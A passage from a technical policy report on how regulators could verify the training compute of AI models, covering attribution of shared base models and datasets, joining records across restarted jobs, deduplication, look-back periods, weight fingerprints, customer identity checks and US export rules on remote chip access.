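| **Sum** | **6.0** | **46.0** | **14.0** |

The chips performed 14.0 × 10^24 operations, 8.0 × 10^24 for the base model and 6.0 × 10^24 for the fine-tuning. Full attribution counts the base model's compute in each of the five totals, so they add up to 46.0 × 10^24, more than three times the operations performed.

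Full attribution is still correct for a rule that applies to each model separately, because product E's abilities depend on all of the base training, however many other products the company sells. If the verifier divided the base training compute equally among the five products, E's total would fall from 10.5 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could then lower every model's total by releasing more models.

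When accounting for the fleet, the verifier instead checks whether the declared work explains all the computation on the chips. Suppose the chip records for the same period show 25.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The declared work explains 14.0 × 10^24 and leaves 11.0 × 10^24, enough for another model above the EU threshold. If the verifier compared the records with the 46.0 × 10^24 in the models' totals, it would wrongly conclude that the company had declared more than enough work to explain them.

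The two figures can be reconciled by removing the repeated attributions:

**work done for the models = sum of the models' totals − sum over shared pieces of (number of models using the piece − 1) × compute of the piece**

Here that gives 46.0 − (4 × 8.0) = 14.0. This result should be compared with the fleet's records only after adding work that no model's total includes, such as discarded experiments and serving users.

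Synthetic data leads to the same problem. Suppose a company spends 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP generating a private dataset and uses it to train three models, whose training runs take another 6.0, 7.5 and 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission gives no rule for dividing a dataset's compute among models, so presumably each model's total includes all of it. The totals are then 9.0, 10.5 and 11.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and two models pass the EU threshold. If each total included only a third of the dataset's compute, all three models would be below the threshold. Counting the dataset in full for each model also makes the totals add up to 30.5 × 10^24 FLOP, although the chips performed only 24.5 × 10^24.

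A single model label on each chip record isn't enough to calculate both the fleet's total compute and the compute that went into each model. The verifier could instead count each record once in the fleet's total and attach a list of every model that used its results. This list may grow for years, because a company can use an old dataset or base model in a new product. The company would need to keep the records for as long as it reuses the results, even after it withdraws the first model.

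The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as a model, so it would apparently treat the five products in the example as a single model if one company developed them all from the same pre-training run. That model's total might then be the full 14.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring even product A under the stricter duties. The guidelines don't say whether a developer should add up the compute of parallel versions in this way. A separate total for each version would better reflect the compute used to make it.

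### When another company modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may have used very little compute itself. Counting all of the original model's training compute toward the fine-tuned version would give that version a large total, and could impose duties meant for leading developers on thousands of small businesses. The European Commission therefore sets a threshold, and the company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

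Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit for modifying it is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tuned the model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be well below that. Exceeding the limit would take about 8.8 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost roughly $18 million at late 2024 rental prices. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently be this large and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

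The limit is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed limit would let companies change small models much more than large ones before any duty applied. The version of California's vetoed SB 1047 described by the California State Assembly used a fixed limit. It covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

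If the modifying company can't be expected to know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a model of Llama's size would then become a provider only because it lacked this information. The rule encourages companies to ask for the total, but a developer that keeps its compute secret can leave its customers with stricter limits.

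A company that does become a provider must document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

The rule leaves a gap just below the EU threshold. Suppose the original model took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.0 × 10^24. The total for the resulting model is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so by the one-third test it is not the model's provider. The first company's own model is still below the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) stresses that whether a change is significant depends on the individual case, so the Commission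 could still find the second company responsible. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on the compute total.

SB 53 has no one-third rule. It counts the original training as part of a modified model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that makes a small change to another company's model probably wouldn't qualify. The outcome is less certain for a company that makes a large change but uses fewer than 10^26 operations of its own, because it is unclear whether the original developer's compute counts as compute that the second company "used".

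## Joining records across restarted jobs and shared chips

Once a rule defines which work counts, the verifier has to find that work in the records. This is hard even when the developer is honest, because large training runs crash, restart, change size and share machines with other work, and each of these fragments the records.

### What scheduling software logs

Scheduling software takes jobs from users, holds them in a queue and assigns machines to them. Its log typically gives each job's identifier, the user or project behind it, the machines it occupied, its start and end times, and how it ended, but not how many operations it performed. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, measures each job by multiplying its running time by its number of chips. A minimal chip record shows how much work a chip did but not for whom, so the verifier has to match the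 two logs by chip and time.

Matching records is harder because one training run can span many jobs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 4 million jobs over 11 months on two Meta clusters with about 24,000 chips in total. On the larger cluster, 60% of jobs completed, 24% failed and 10% lost their machines to jobs with higher priority. The scheduler, Slurm, limited each job to seven days, so a 60-day run there would have needed at least nine jobs even if nothing had gone wrong.

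Whether a job gets a new identifier after a crash depends on how the operator has set up the cluster. On Meta's clusters, a job that ended because of a failed hardware check went back into the queue automatically under the same identifier, and one job that used 1,024 chips was requeued this way 35 times. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models whose developers had to submit a new job by hand after every interruption. The same fault would have left one identifier on Meta's clusters and two for Salamandra, so the number of identifiers does not reliably show the number of runs.

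Kokolis and colleagues use the term "job run" for all the jobs that belong to one training task, even if the jobs have different identifiers. A verifier needs to group records this way, but to do so they must already know which jobs served the same task. Meta's engineers could find that out, but an outsider often can't.

The verifier can ignore most jobs. More than 90% of the jobs on Meta's clusters used less than one eight-chip server, and together they used less than 10% of the chip time.

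### How often large runs restart

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the best-known figures on interruptions. During 54 days of pre-training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned and 419 were not. It traced about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all recoveries, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. More than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes on average. The 54 days were only part of the pre-training, so the full count was presumably higher.

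Newer reports show the same pattern on smaller clusters:

| Training | Chips | Period | Recorded pieces or interruptions | One every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 54 days | 466 interruptions | 2.8 hours |
| A ByteDance language model | 1,000 | 10 days | 28 uninterrupted periods | 8.6 hours |
| Solar Open, a Korean model | 480 | 73 days | 224 sessions | 7.8 hours |
| Beam, pre-training only | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 recoveries | 5.1 hours |

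The rows don't measure quite the same thing. The ByteDance figure comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which calls each uninterrupted period a "run". A verifier who took that word literally would count 28 training runs instead of one. Many of ByteDance's restarts were also deliberate. Over three months, its platform logged 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data, 17% of all recorded incidents. Engineers sometimes went back several steps to check that new code reproduced the old results.

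Wan and colleagues also write that Meta had one hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure matches the average time between all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Hardware faults alone occurred about every four hours.

The Solar Open figure comes from Lablup's report *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup supplied the cluster's management software. Many of the 224 sessions did no training. Of 104 sessions that staff started individually by hand, only 13 reached training, and one series of automatic retries failed 30 times in a row. Failed starts like these add many identifiers but hardly any compute, so losing some of them would barely change the verifier's total.

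Restarts also change which chips a run uses. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model with 65 billion weights on 60 servers (480 chips), with four more servers in reserve. When a server failed, the developers swapped in a spare and relaunched from the latest checkpoint. A verifier who counted only the original 480 chips would miss a little more of the run with each swap.

The number of chips used in a training run can change substantially. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on 6,144 chips, then reinforcement learning on about 10,500. During reinforcement learning, the company used five different configurations for the group of chips that updated the weights, carrying over the training state each time it resized the group. If a developer moves a run to another cluster, a different scheduler assigns new job identifiers, and the two schedulers may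 issue the same number to unrelated jobs. The verifier should therefore store the cluster name and each attempt's start time with every job identifier.

### Three ways to link a job to a run

The verifier can join records using the developer's label for the run, the scheduler's identifier, or signs in the records that chips were working together.

| Link | Who produces it | Who could falsify it | Likely honest mistake |
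|---|---|---|---|
| Run label | The developer's staff | The developer | Someone copies an old job's settings and forgets to change the label |
| Job identifier | The scheduling software | Whoever operates the scheduler | One run has many identifiers after manual restarts |
| Inference from activity | The provider or the verifier | Mainly the provider, which holds the network logs | Two jobs on the same machines look like one |

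Lablup treated consecutive sessions with the same task name as a single chain of retries, and found 12 chains with 73 attempts between them. This works well for quick retries, because the software reuses the name automatically. It is less reliable over a whole campaign. The sessions carried version names from v2 to v5, and the name alone doesn't show whether a new version is a fresh model or the old one with changed settings.

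A job identifier is only as independent as whoever runs the scheduler that assigns it. The developer runs the scheduler on its own cluster and may also run it on rented machines, in which case the provider sees the machines but not the jobs. Some sites let users tell the Slurm scheduler to start one job only after another has ended. A log of that instruction is useful evidence that the two jobs are part of the same training run, although users also chain jobs that do different things, such as training a model and then testing it.

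Inference doesn't need the customer's account at all. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, developed a method for a cloud platform whose staff could see which machines each customer rented but not how the customer divided them among jobs. The method works from network logs:

1. It puts two chips in the same group whenever data passes between them, and repeats this for all the traffic in a short window.
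2. Some chips exchange data only inside their own server, where the network switches can't observe it. The method therefore merges any groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.
3. Each resulting group counts as one job.

Jiang and colleagues report that their system identified training jobs on a production platform with 100% accuracy from one minute of traffic. They built it to find out why jobs were slow, and its users had no reason to mislead it. The second step would also wrongly merge two separate jobs if each used half the chips in the same servers.

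A bigger limit for the verifier is that the method only identifies which chips are working together at one moment. It can show that 10,000 chips worked together on Monday and that 9,992 of them worked together on Tuesday, but not whether both jobs were training the same model.

The time between two jobs helps only a little in deciding whether they belong to the same training run. On the Solar Open cluster, automatic retries began a median of 11 minutes after the previous session ended, with very little variation, while manual restarts took anywhere from no time to more than seven hours. A rule that joined any two jobs on the same chips less than 15 minutes apart would catch the typical automatic retry but miss some manual restarts. It could also easily join one model's last job to the next model's first, because sessions spanning 60 of the cluster's 63 servers occupied it about 97% of the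 time, mostly on the same machines.

Two jobs are part of the same run if the second started from weights the first had saved. The most direct evidence is a record of which checkpoint each job loaded, preferably with its cryptographic fingerprint. Storage logs can provide supporting evidence. Lablup detected 523 checkpoint saves from bursts of writing to the storage system, and after a restart the servers typically spent about half an hour loading. Heavy reading at the start of a job doesn't prove that it continued an earlier run, since a new run also has to load its training data, but a log that names the files would usually show which it was.

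A sensible arrangement would be for the developer to give each run one label and attach it to every job in the run, along with the fingerprint of the checkpoint the job loaded. The verifier could then use the scheduler's identifiers and the network traffic to look for jobs whose labels seem wrong. This adds little work for a developer whose software already saves and loads checkpoints automatically.

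### Chips used in turn

When tenants use a chip one after another, the verifier can assign its work by time, provided the chip's records begin and end when the tenants change. Suppose a chip writes one record an hour, but tenant A leaves at half past and tenant B spends the remaining half hour loading a checkpoint. If the chip runs at 40% utilisation for A, it performs 0.72 × 10^18 operations for A and almost none for B. Dividing the record by time would assign 0.36 × 10^18 operations to each tenant, so half of A's work would be counted as B's.

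The remedy is to read the counter whenever a job starts or ends, or to keep the time between readings short. If the example cluster of 10,000 chips switched between jobs 100 times during a run, hourly readings would leave up to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP uncertain, or 7% of the run's 2.1 × 10^25. Monitoring software on the Solar Open cluster collected data every 30 seconds. At that interval, the uncertain share would fall below 0.1%.

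Gaps in the middle of a run need the same care. During Beam's pre-training, the cluster spent 1.7 of the 21.9 days on other purposes, and restarts and lost work took up several more. Reflection AI gives a peak rate of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and an average utilisation of 18% while training steps were running. The chip formula then gives quite different totals for different choices of time:

| Time used in the formula | Days | Total FLOP |
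|---|---|---|
| From first step to last | 21.9 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Without the other purposes | 20.2 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Only steps that the final model kept | 16.9 | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The model-based rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, from 23.4 billion active weights and 23.8 trillion tokens. The third row comes closest to this, as expected, because a utilisation figure has to be multiplied by the hours it covers, and the 18% covers only the time the chips spent on training steps. A verifier who multiplied it by the full calendar time would overstate the run's compute by about 40%.

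### Chips divided among several users at once

An operator can also let several tenants use one chip at the same time, by giving each a fixed part of the chip's processors and memory or by switching rapidly between their programs. Some readings may then be available for each part or program, and others, such as those from a probe on the power cable, only for the whole chip. Since this varies with the chip model and the operator's settings, a reporting rule should require the operator to state what each reading covers.

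The verifier can then apportion the work as follows:

- If there is a separate count for each tenant, use it, and check that the counts don't add up to more than the chip's total.
- If there is only a total for the chip, divide it in proportion to some measure of each tenant's activity.
- If nobody measured activity, divide it by the share of the chip that each tenant had reserved.
- In the last two cases, also calculate a minimum, with none of the shared work in the run, and a maximum, with all of it.

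Reserved shares are a weak basis for estimating compute because tenants use what they reserve to very different degrees. *SAKURAONE* found that utilisation varied systematically with job size, even within one language-model project. The "GPU utilisation" figure on monitoring dashboards doesn't help either, because it doesn't show what fraction of a chip's processors is working. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019), an older study of Microsoft's clusters, points out this limitation.

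The minimum and maximum are often enough. Suppose that 1,000 of the example run's 10,000 chips were shared with another tenant for all 60 days. The run's total would be between 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP (if the other tenant did all the work on those chips) and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (if it did none). Both figures are above the EU threshold, so the regulator doesn't need to work out how the shared chips were divided. Large training runs also usually use whole chips, and mostly whole servers, so shared chips are more of a problem for small jobs, which rarely affect whether a model crosses a threshold.

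### Machines that train and serve

Mixed use of a machine or rack is more common in large runs. Reflection AI gave the main job 64 of the 72 chips in each rack. The other eight were spares that ran lower-priority work in the meantime. Pre-training on 6,144 chips therefore occupied 96 racks, which held another 768 chips. A verifier who had only a power reading or a bill for each rack would overcount the run's chips by 12.5%.

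During Beam's reinforcement learning, some chips updated the model's weights while 3.9 to 5.4 times as many generated attempts for it to learn from. Only about 1,600 to 2,100 of the 10,500 chips were updating weights at any time, and the split changed during the campaign. Both kinds of work probably count under the EU's rule, so moving a chip from one to the other doesn't change the total. If the generating chips also answered customer requests, that work would have to be excluded because it doesn't count as training.

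If the same chips both train models and serve customers, the verifier can estimate the customers' share from the serving software's log. A model with 23.4 billion active weights needs about 4.7 × 10^10 FLOP to process one token. If the log shows a trillion tokens for customers, the verifier can subtract 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP from the chips' total. However, the operator writes this log and could lower the training total by overstating the number of tokens. The verifier should compare the log with bills or with the traffic leaving the data centre before accepting a large subtraction.

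### Removing duplicate records

Several systems may log the same work. The chip's firmware counts operations, software on the host machine reads the chip's counters, the provider bills for the hours, and the developer keeps its own training log. Even one machine can produce duplicate records. Each server in the Solar Open cluster ran four monitoring programs, two of which collected the power draw of the same chips.

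Adding all these records together would multiply the total. To prevent this, the verifier needs a unique identity for each chip and a rule that no moment of a chip's time may count twice:

**run's total = sum over distinct chips of the work in each chip's non-overlapping intervals that belong to the run**

Usage records should identify each chip itself rather than its position in a named server. Technicians replaced at least one faulty chip on the Solar Open cluster during training, and if the records had listed only positions, the old and new chips would have looked like the same chip. A chip moved to another server would look like two.

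Records from different systems rarely cover the same intervals. If the chip's record covers 12:00 to 13:00 and the host's covers 12:30 to 13:30, adding them counts the middle half hour twice. To avoid this, the verifier can split the time wherever either record starts or ends, which gives three half-hour pieces, and count the usage in each piece from only one record. This works only if the systems' clocks agree.

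Merging duplicate records is better than deleting one set, because they contain different information. The chip's record has the best count of operations, while the host's record may be the only one that identifies the job or tenant. If the chip's record is missing for some hour, the host's record can fill the gap. The provider's bill is most useful for checking hours. Seferis and Fist note that customers state in advance which machines they want and for how long, so a provider's record may describe a reservation rather than the work done.

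A ledger for a slightly larger cluster shows how much duplicates can matter. The cluster has 12,000 chips, with the same peak rate (10^15 FLOP/s), utilisation (40%) and duration (60 days) as the earlier example. Each chip and its host both log every hour of work, and a second tenant has 2,000 of the chips for all 60 days.

| Stage | Hourly records | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All records added together | 34.6 million | 5.0 × 10^25 |
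| One record for each chip and hour | 17.3 million | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Without the second tenant's 2,000 chips | 14.4 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first total is 2.4 times the correct one. It would still pass a check against the chips' peak rate, because two records at 40% add up to only 80%. But 80% utilisation is well above the usual range for language models, which should prompt the verifier to look for duplicates.

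The order of the steps also matters. If only the host's records name the tenant, a verifier who removed the second tenant before merging the records would delete 2,000 chips from the host's set but leave all 12,000 in the chips' own set. The sum would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Merging first attaches the tenant's name to each chip's own count, so removing the tenant then removes both records.

This developer would be over the EU threshold and under California's at every stage. But a smaller run that took 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to have taken 1.2 × 10^25 if every record had a duplicate, and its developer could face duties that don't apply to it.

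### Merging two runs or dividing one

Counting duplicates or other tenants' work always raises the total, while mistakes about which jobs belong together can raise or lower it. Suppose the records of the 10,000-chip cluster show three consecutive 20-day jobs of 0.69 × 10^25 FLOP each.

| What the jobs did | Verifier treats them as one run | Verifier treats them as three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one model | 2.1 × 10^25, correct | 0.69 × 10^25 each, too low |
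| Trained three separate models | 2.1 × 10^25, too high | 0.69 × 10^25 each, correct |

The minimal chip records, the cluster's total and a customer's bill would be the same in both rows, so checking the sum against the whole fleet can't reveal either mistake.

Even a matching method that is right 99% of the time will probably make mistakes over hundreds of restarts. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54 days had produced a new identifier, the verifier would have had to make 466 correct links. If errors were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be about 1%, or 63% with a method that was right 99.9% of the time. The 99% method would miss between four and five links on average, splitting the record into pieces. At 40% utilisation the 54 days come to about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the pieces would average a little over 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the EU threshold,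 although the largest piece might well exceed it.

This is a reason to join jobs when the evidence is unclear and let the developer show that they were separate. An honest developer can usually do so by producing the settings and random starting weights of the second model. A verifier who instead treated unclear jobs as separate would depend on the developer to volunteer links that raise its own compute total.

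But the verifier should presume that consecutive jobs on the same chips belong to one run only if there is also some sign of shared weights, such as a common label, a matching model size or a checkpoint loaded at the start. Without that condition, every model trained on the cluster would count as part of a single run that never ended, and the total would pass California's threshold after about 290 days whatever the cluster had been doing.

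## Runs split across time, accounts and owners

Job labels and shared machines help a verifier connect the restarts of a run on one cluster. They help less when months pass between jobs or when the records name different customers. Splitting a run doesn't change the total compute legally attributed to the model, but the verifier may find only part of that compute in the records.

### How far back the verifier adds

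If the three 20-day jobs on the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example trained one model, the training run used 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6.9 × 10^24 per job.

The table assumes that the verifier adds up all of a customer's work over a look-back period ending on the last day of the third job. It compares jobs that ran without a break with jobs that began 180 days apart. The last column shows how many H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP if a customer ran them at 40% utilisation for the whole look-back period, whatever the work was.

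| Look-back period | Total without a break (10^24 FLOP) | Total with jobs 180 days apart (10^24 FLOP) | H100s that reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 6.9 | 6.9 | 14,500 |
| 30 days | 10.4 | 6.9 | 9,600 |
| 180 days | 20.7 | 6.9 | 1,600 |
| 1 year | 20.7 | 15.6 | 790 |
| 18 months | 20.7 | 20.7 | 530 |
| 3 years | 20.7 | 20.7 | 260 |

A 30-day look-back is just long enough to put the unbroken run over the threshold. With the jobs 180 days apart, even a 180-day look-back finds only the last one. A longer look-back misses less, but it also catches customers with a few hundred chips who may never have trained a large model. Seferis and Fist's proposed rate limit would flag each of the three jobs separately, but it wouldn't show that they trained the same model.

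### What the economics of training justify

A developer can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but starting early means using older hardware and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, model this trade-off for a run that has to finish by a fixed date. If the things a developer gains by waiting improve at a combined rate of g per year, the useful compute from a run of L years is proportional to:

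**L × e^(−g × L)**

The first factor is the training time, and the second is the penalty for starting L years before the deadline. The product is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. A run longer than that loses to a rival that starts later with better equipment. The answer depends on what improves in the meantime:

| What improves while the developer waits | g | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
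| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

In May 2026, they added a case in which all three improve and the developer can buy new chips during the run. The limit in that case is 10.2 months.

Seferis and Fist cite this work for their assumption that developers want to finish within about 18 months, although the work's headline figure is 14 to 15 months. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI estimates 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware performance per dollar rises by 35%.

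A developer can train for longer than these optimal lengths, but the run will yield less useful compute. With Epoch AI's central rates, the formula implies that an 18-month run yields 70% as much useful compute as a run of optimal length, and a three-year run yields 17%. If the optimal length is 14.2 months, the top of the interval, the figures are 97% and 55%. A developer with a strong reason to avoid notice might accept such a loss, so an 18-month look-back seems too short.

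Sevilla and colleagues don't expect the model to apply to rented chips when a run needs only a small part of the available capacity. Developers who rent have an incentive to wait and then train briefly on many chips, which suggests even shorter runs. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers do not generally plan runs to get the most compute per dollar, though it finds the upper bounds plausible. The model also assumes that the chips train throughout, so if they do other work between jobs, a pause costs the developer less than the formula implies.

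A reasonable compromise would be to add up customers' work over 18 months as a routine check, and to keep the records for at least three years in case inspectors need them. Neither period should limit the legal total, since a developer may continue training a model that is four years old.

### Matching final and starting weights

In a sequential split, each job has to start from the weights that the previous one produced. A job that started from random weights would train a new model from scratch, and its compute would count toward that model. The developer therefore has to transfer a large file from one job to the next, about 810 gigabytes for the weights of Llama 3.1 405B.

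Providers already record how much data enters and leaves a cluster. If one account sends out about 810 gigabytes at the end of a job and another takes in the same amount before its own job begins, the verifier has a reason to investigate whether the two jobs are parts of the same training run. This evidence is weak because moving training data also causes large transfers.

The cryptographic fingerprints in Shavit's design suggest a stronger test. If each large job registered a fingerprint of its starting weights and another of its final weights, a verifier could join any two jobs whose codes matched, whatever the dates and customer names. In this example, letters stand for the codes, and job 4 trains a second model from the weights that job 1 produced:

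| Job | Customer | Starting weights | Final weights | Work in the job (10^24 FLOP) | Model's total so far (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Random | A | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | Q | A | B | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 3 | R | B | C | 6.9 | 20.7 |
| 4 | S | A | D | 2.0 | 8.9 |

The verifier follows each chain back to random weights and adds the work along it. Model C is above the EU threshold and model D is below it. A sum over all four customers would give 22.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is not the total for any model. The verifier can calculate these totals without knowing who the customers are or seeing any weights.

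Two fingerprints match only if every bit of the weights is the same. A developer who converts the weights to another number format between jobs, or divides the model differently among the chips, would break the match without meaning to. So the rules would have to specify one standard format and order for the whole model, and require developers to register any conversion.

A missing match also doesn't prove that a job trained a new model. It would be safer to require every large job to start either from registered weights or from random weights that the verifier can reproduce from a seed, as Shavit proposes. The verifier would treat any other start as unexplained and ask the developer about it.

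Someone also has to take the fingerprints. Providers normally don't look at a customer's weights, and a customer could register false fingerprints. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that, after two to four years of integration work, chips and servers could attest to such details without revealing them. Fingerprints at the start and end of a job come at predictable times, so random snapshots would still be needed to check them. If a snapshot were taken from job 3, the developer would have to explain where weights B came from, which would lead back to job 2.

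### Finding the person behind several accounts

Until fingerprints of this kind exist, a verifier has to link accounts mainly by finding out who controls them, because Seferis and Fist's Algorithm 2 adds up only one customer's jobs at a time.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government make compute providers check the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. They suggested starting at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. A provider would collect:

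- the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number;
- the names of its directors and senior managers;
- the name, date of birth, nationality and home address of each beneficial owner;
- the purpose of the computing and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer rents it on.

A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even through other companies. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. If P, Q and R in the example were companies with the same beneficial owner, the verifier could add their jobs together.

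The provider would check these details against government registers. Egan and Heim also proposed the chip-hour warnings that Ansari describes, and suggested levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. Under the EU threshold, each 20-day job would trigger the 50% warning on day 15, and none would reach 80%. Three providers would then each have one warning about one customer. They would have to compare the owners behind the warnings to see that the jobs might belong together.

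Shell companies can hide those owners. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected a US rule to help by requiring companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury from January 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider can't rely on those disclosures for American customers. Egan and Heim also suggest government investigations and spot checks, which seem manageable while only a few companies buy this much compute.

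Different owners may also be independent of each other. One company could train a model in job 1 and sell it to another, which continues training it in job 2. Tracing the weights from job 1 to job 2 still gives the right total. Under the EU's one-third rule, the buyer would become the provider of the modified model if job 2 used more than a third of job 1's compute.

### What carries over from money-laundering rules

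US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. They must treat several transactions in one business day as a single transaction if they know that the same person made them, or had them made, and the total exceeds $10,000. Dividing transactions to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally.

Egan and Heim write that few banks complied with the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce it. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. Compute providers might behave the same way, so Egan and Heim recommend substantial penalties for deliberate violations and rewards for employees who report them.

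Adding by person also works well for compute. A rule could cover work done "by or for" one developer, so that a subsidiary or hired contractor would not count as a separate customer. The one-day limit would be too short, because the example cluster performs only 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a day, about 3% of the EU threshold.

Cash is also easier to add up than chip usage. A bank can add two $6,000 payments by one person to get $12,000 without knowing what they were for, but two jobs by one developer count towards the same total only if they contributed to the same model. A bank can therefore decide from its own records whether to file a report, while a compute provider can only say that a customer's jobs might add up to a large run.

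A law against structuring would have to punish developers only for splitting a training run to avoid a legal duty, because runs are also split for ordinary reasons. Crashes divide them into many jobs, and developers change providers because of price or availability. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence of intent, such as internal messages. The offence would be most useful where a duty depends on the size of each job or account. It would be less useful under the EU's threshold, which applies to cumulative compute, because a developer that crosses it and fails to notify the Commission already breaks the law, however it split the work.

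### What became of the US proposal

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies check their customers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify customers' identities and report foreign persons they knew were training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says the identity checks originated in an executive order of January 2021.

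The proposal appears never to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

BIS has since introduced a narrower rule through export controls. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 18 January 2027. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the centre will give certain foreign companies access to more than a set amount of computing capacity. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

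The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP.

The rule deals with several problems Egan and Heim identified. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, including sites that share work as a single system. It also covers intermediaries that train models for a restricted company. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that operators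 already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

This gives the US government more information about who rents chips, but only for a limited group of foreign customers. The rule limits capacity at any one time, so it needs no look-back period and produces no total for a training run. It adds up capacity across linked data centres, not one customer's use across unrelated providers.

Its legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now argues that its restrictions have covered such services since 2023.

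### Objections to sharing customer data

Ansari thinks identity checks are straightforward for a single provider but coordination between providers is difficult. Providers compete with one another, and US competition law may restrict what they can share about their customers. Egan and Heim reply that US competition authorities have accepted a similar exchange of information about cyber threats. They recommend official guidance, or a law that protects providers who share data for this purpose. Reporting to a regulator would probably raise fewer competition concerns than sharing data with rivals, because no provider would see another's customer list.

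Customers may object that the scheme exposes their identity and plans. Seferis and Fist would replace legal names with codes, but these are useful only if every provider gives the same owner the same code, so a trusted body that knows the real names would have to assign them. Egan and Heim also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It depends on consistent entries, so tax numbers would work better than names, which companies may spell differently.

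Neither method requires a provider to read a customer's code or training data. The checks on owners are more intrusive, since they involve home addresses and identity documents, but most companies already give such details to their banks. A high threshold would also exempt nearly all customers from these checks, though more would be checked if the verifier needed identities far below that threshold to find split runs.

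Customer checks could also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect a far smaller burden for compute, because few providers sell enough of it and orders this large usually involve negotiations with a sales team. Customers might still move to countries without such checks, so Egan and Heim want common international standards, backed if necessary by limits on US chip exports.

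### When several owners pool their chips

Identity checks can't link companies that have different owners but agree to train a model together. A government might also order several firms to take part. Shavit proposes inspecting all owners as if they were one, so that the verifier doesn't have to find out which ones are cooperating.

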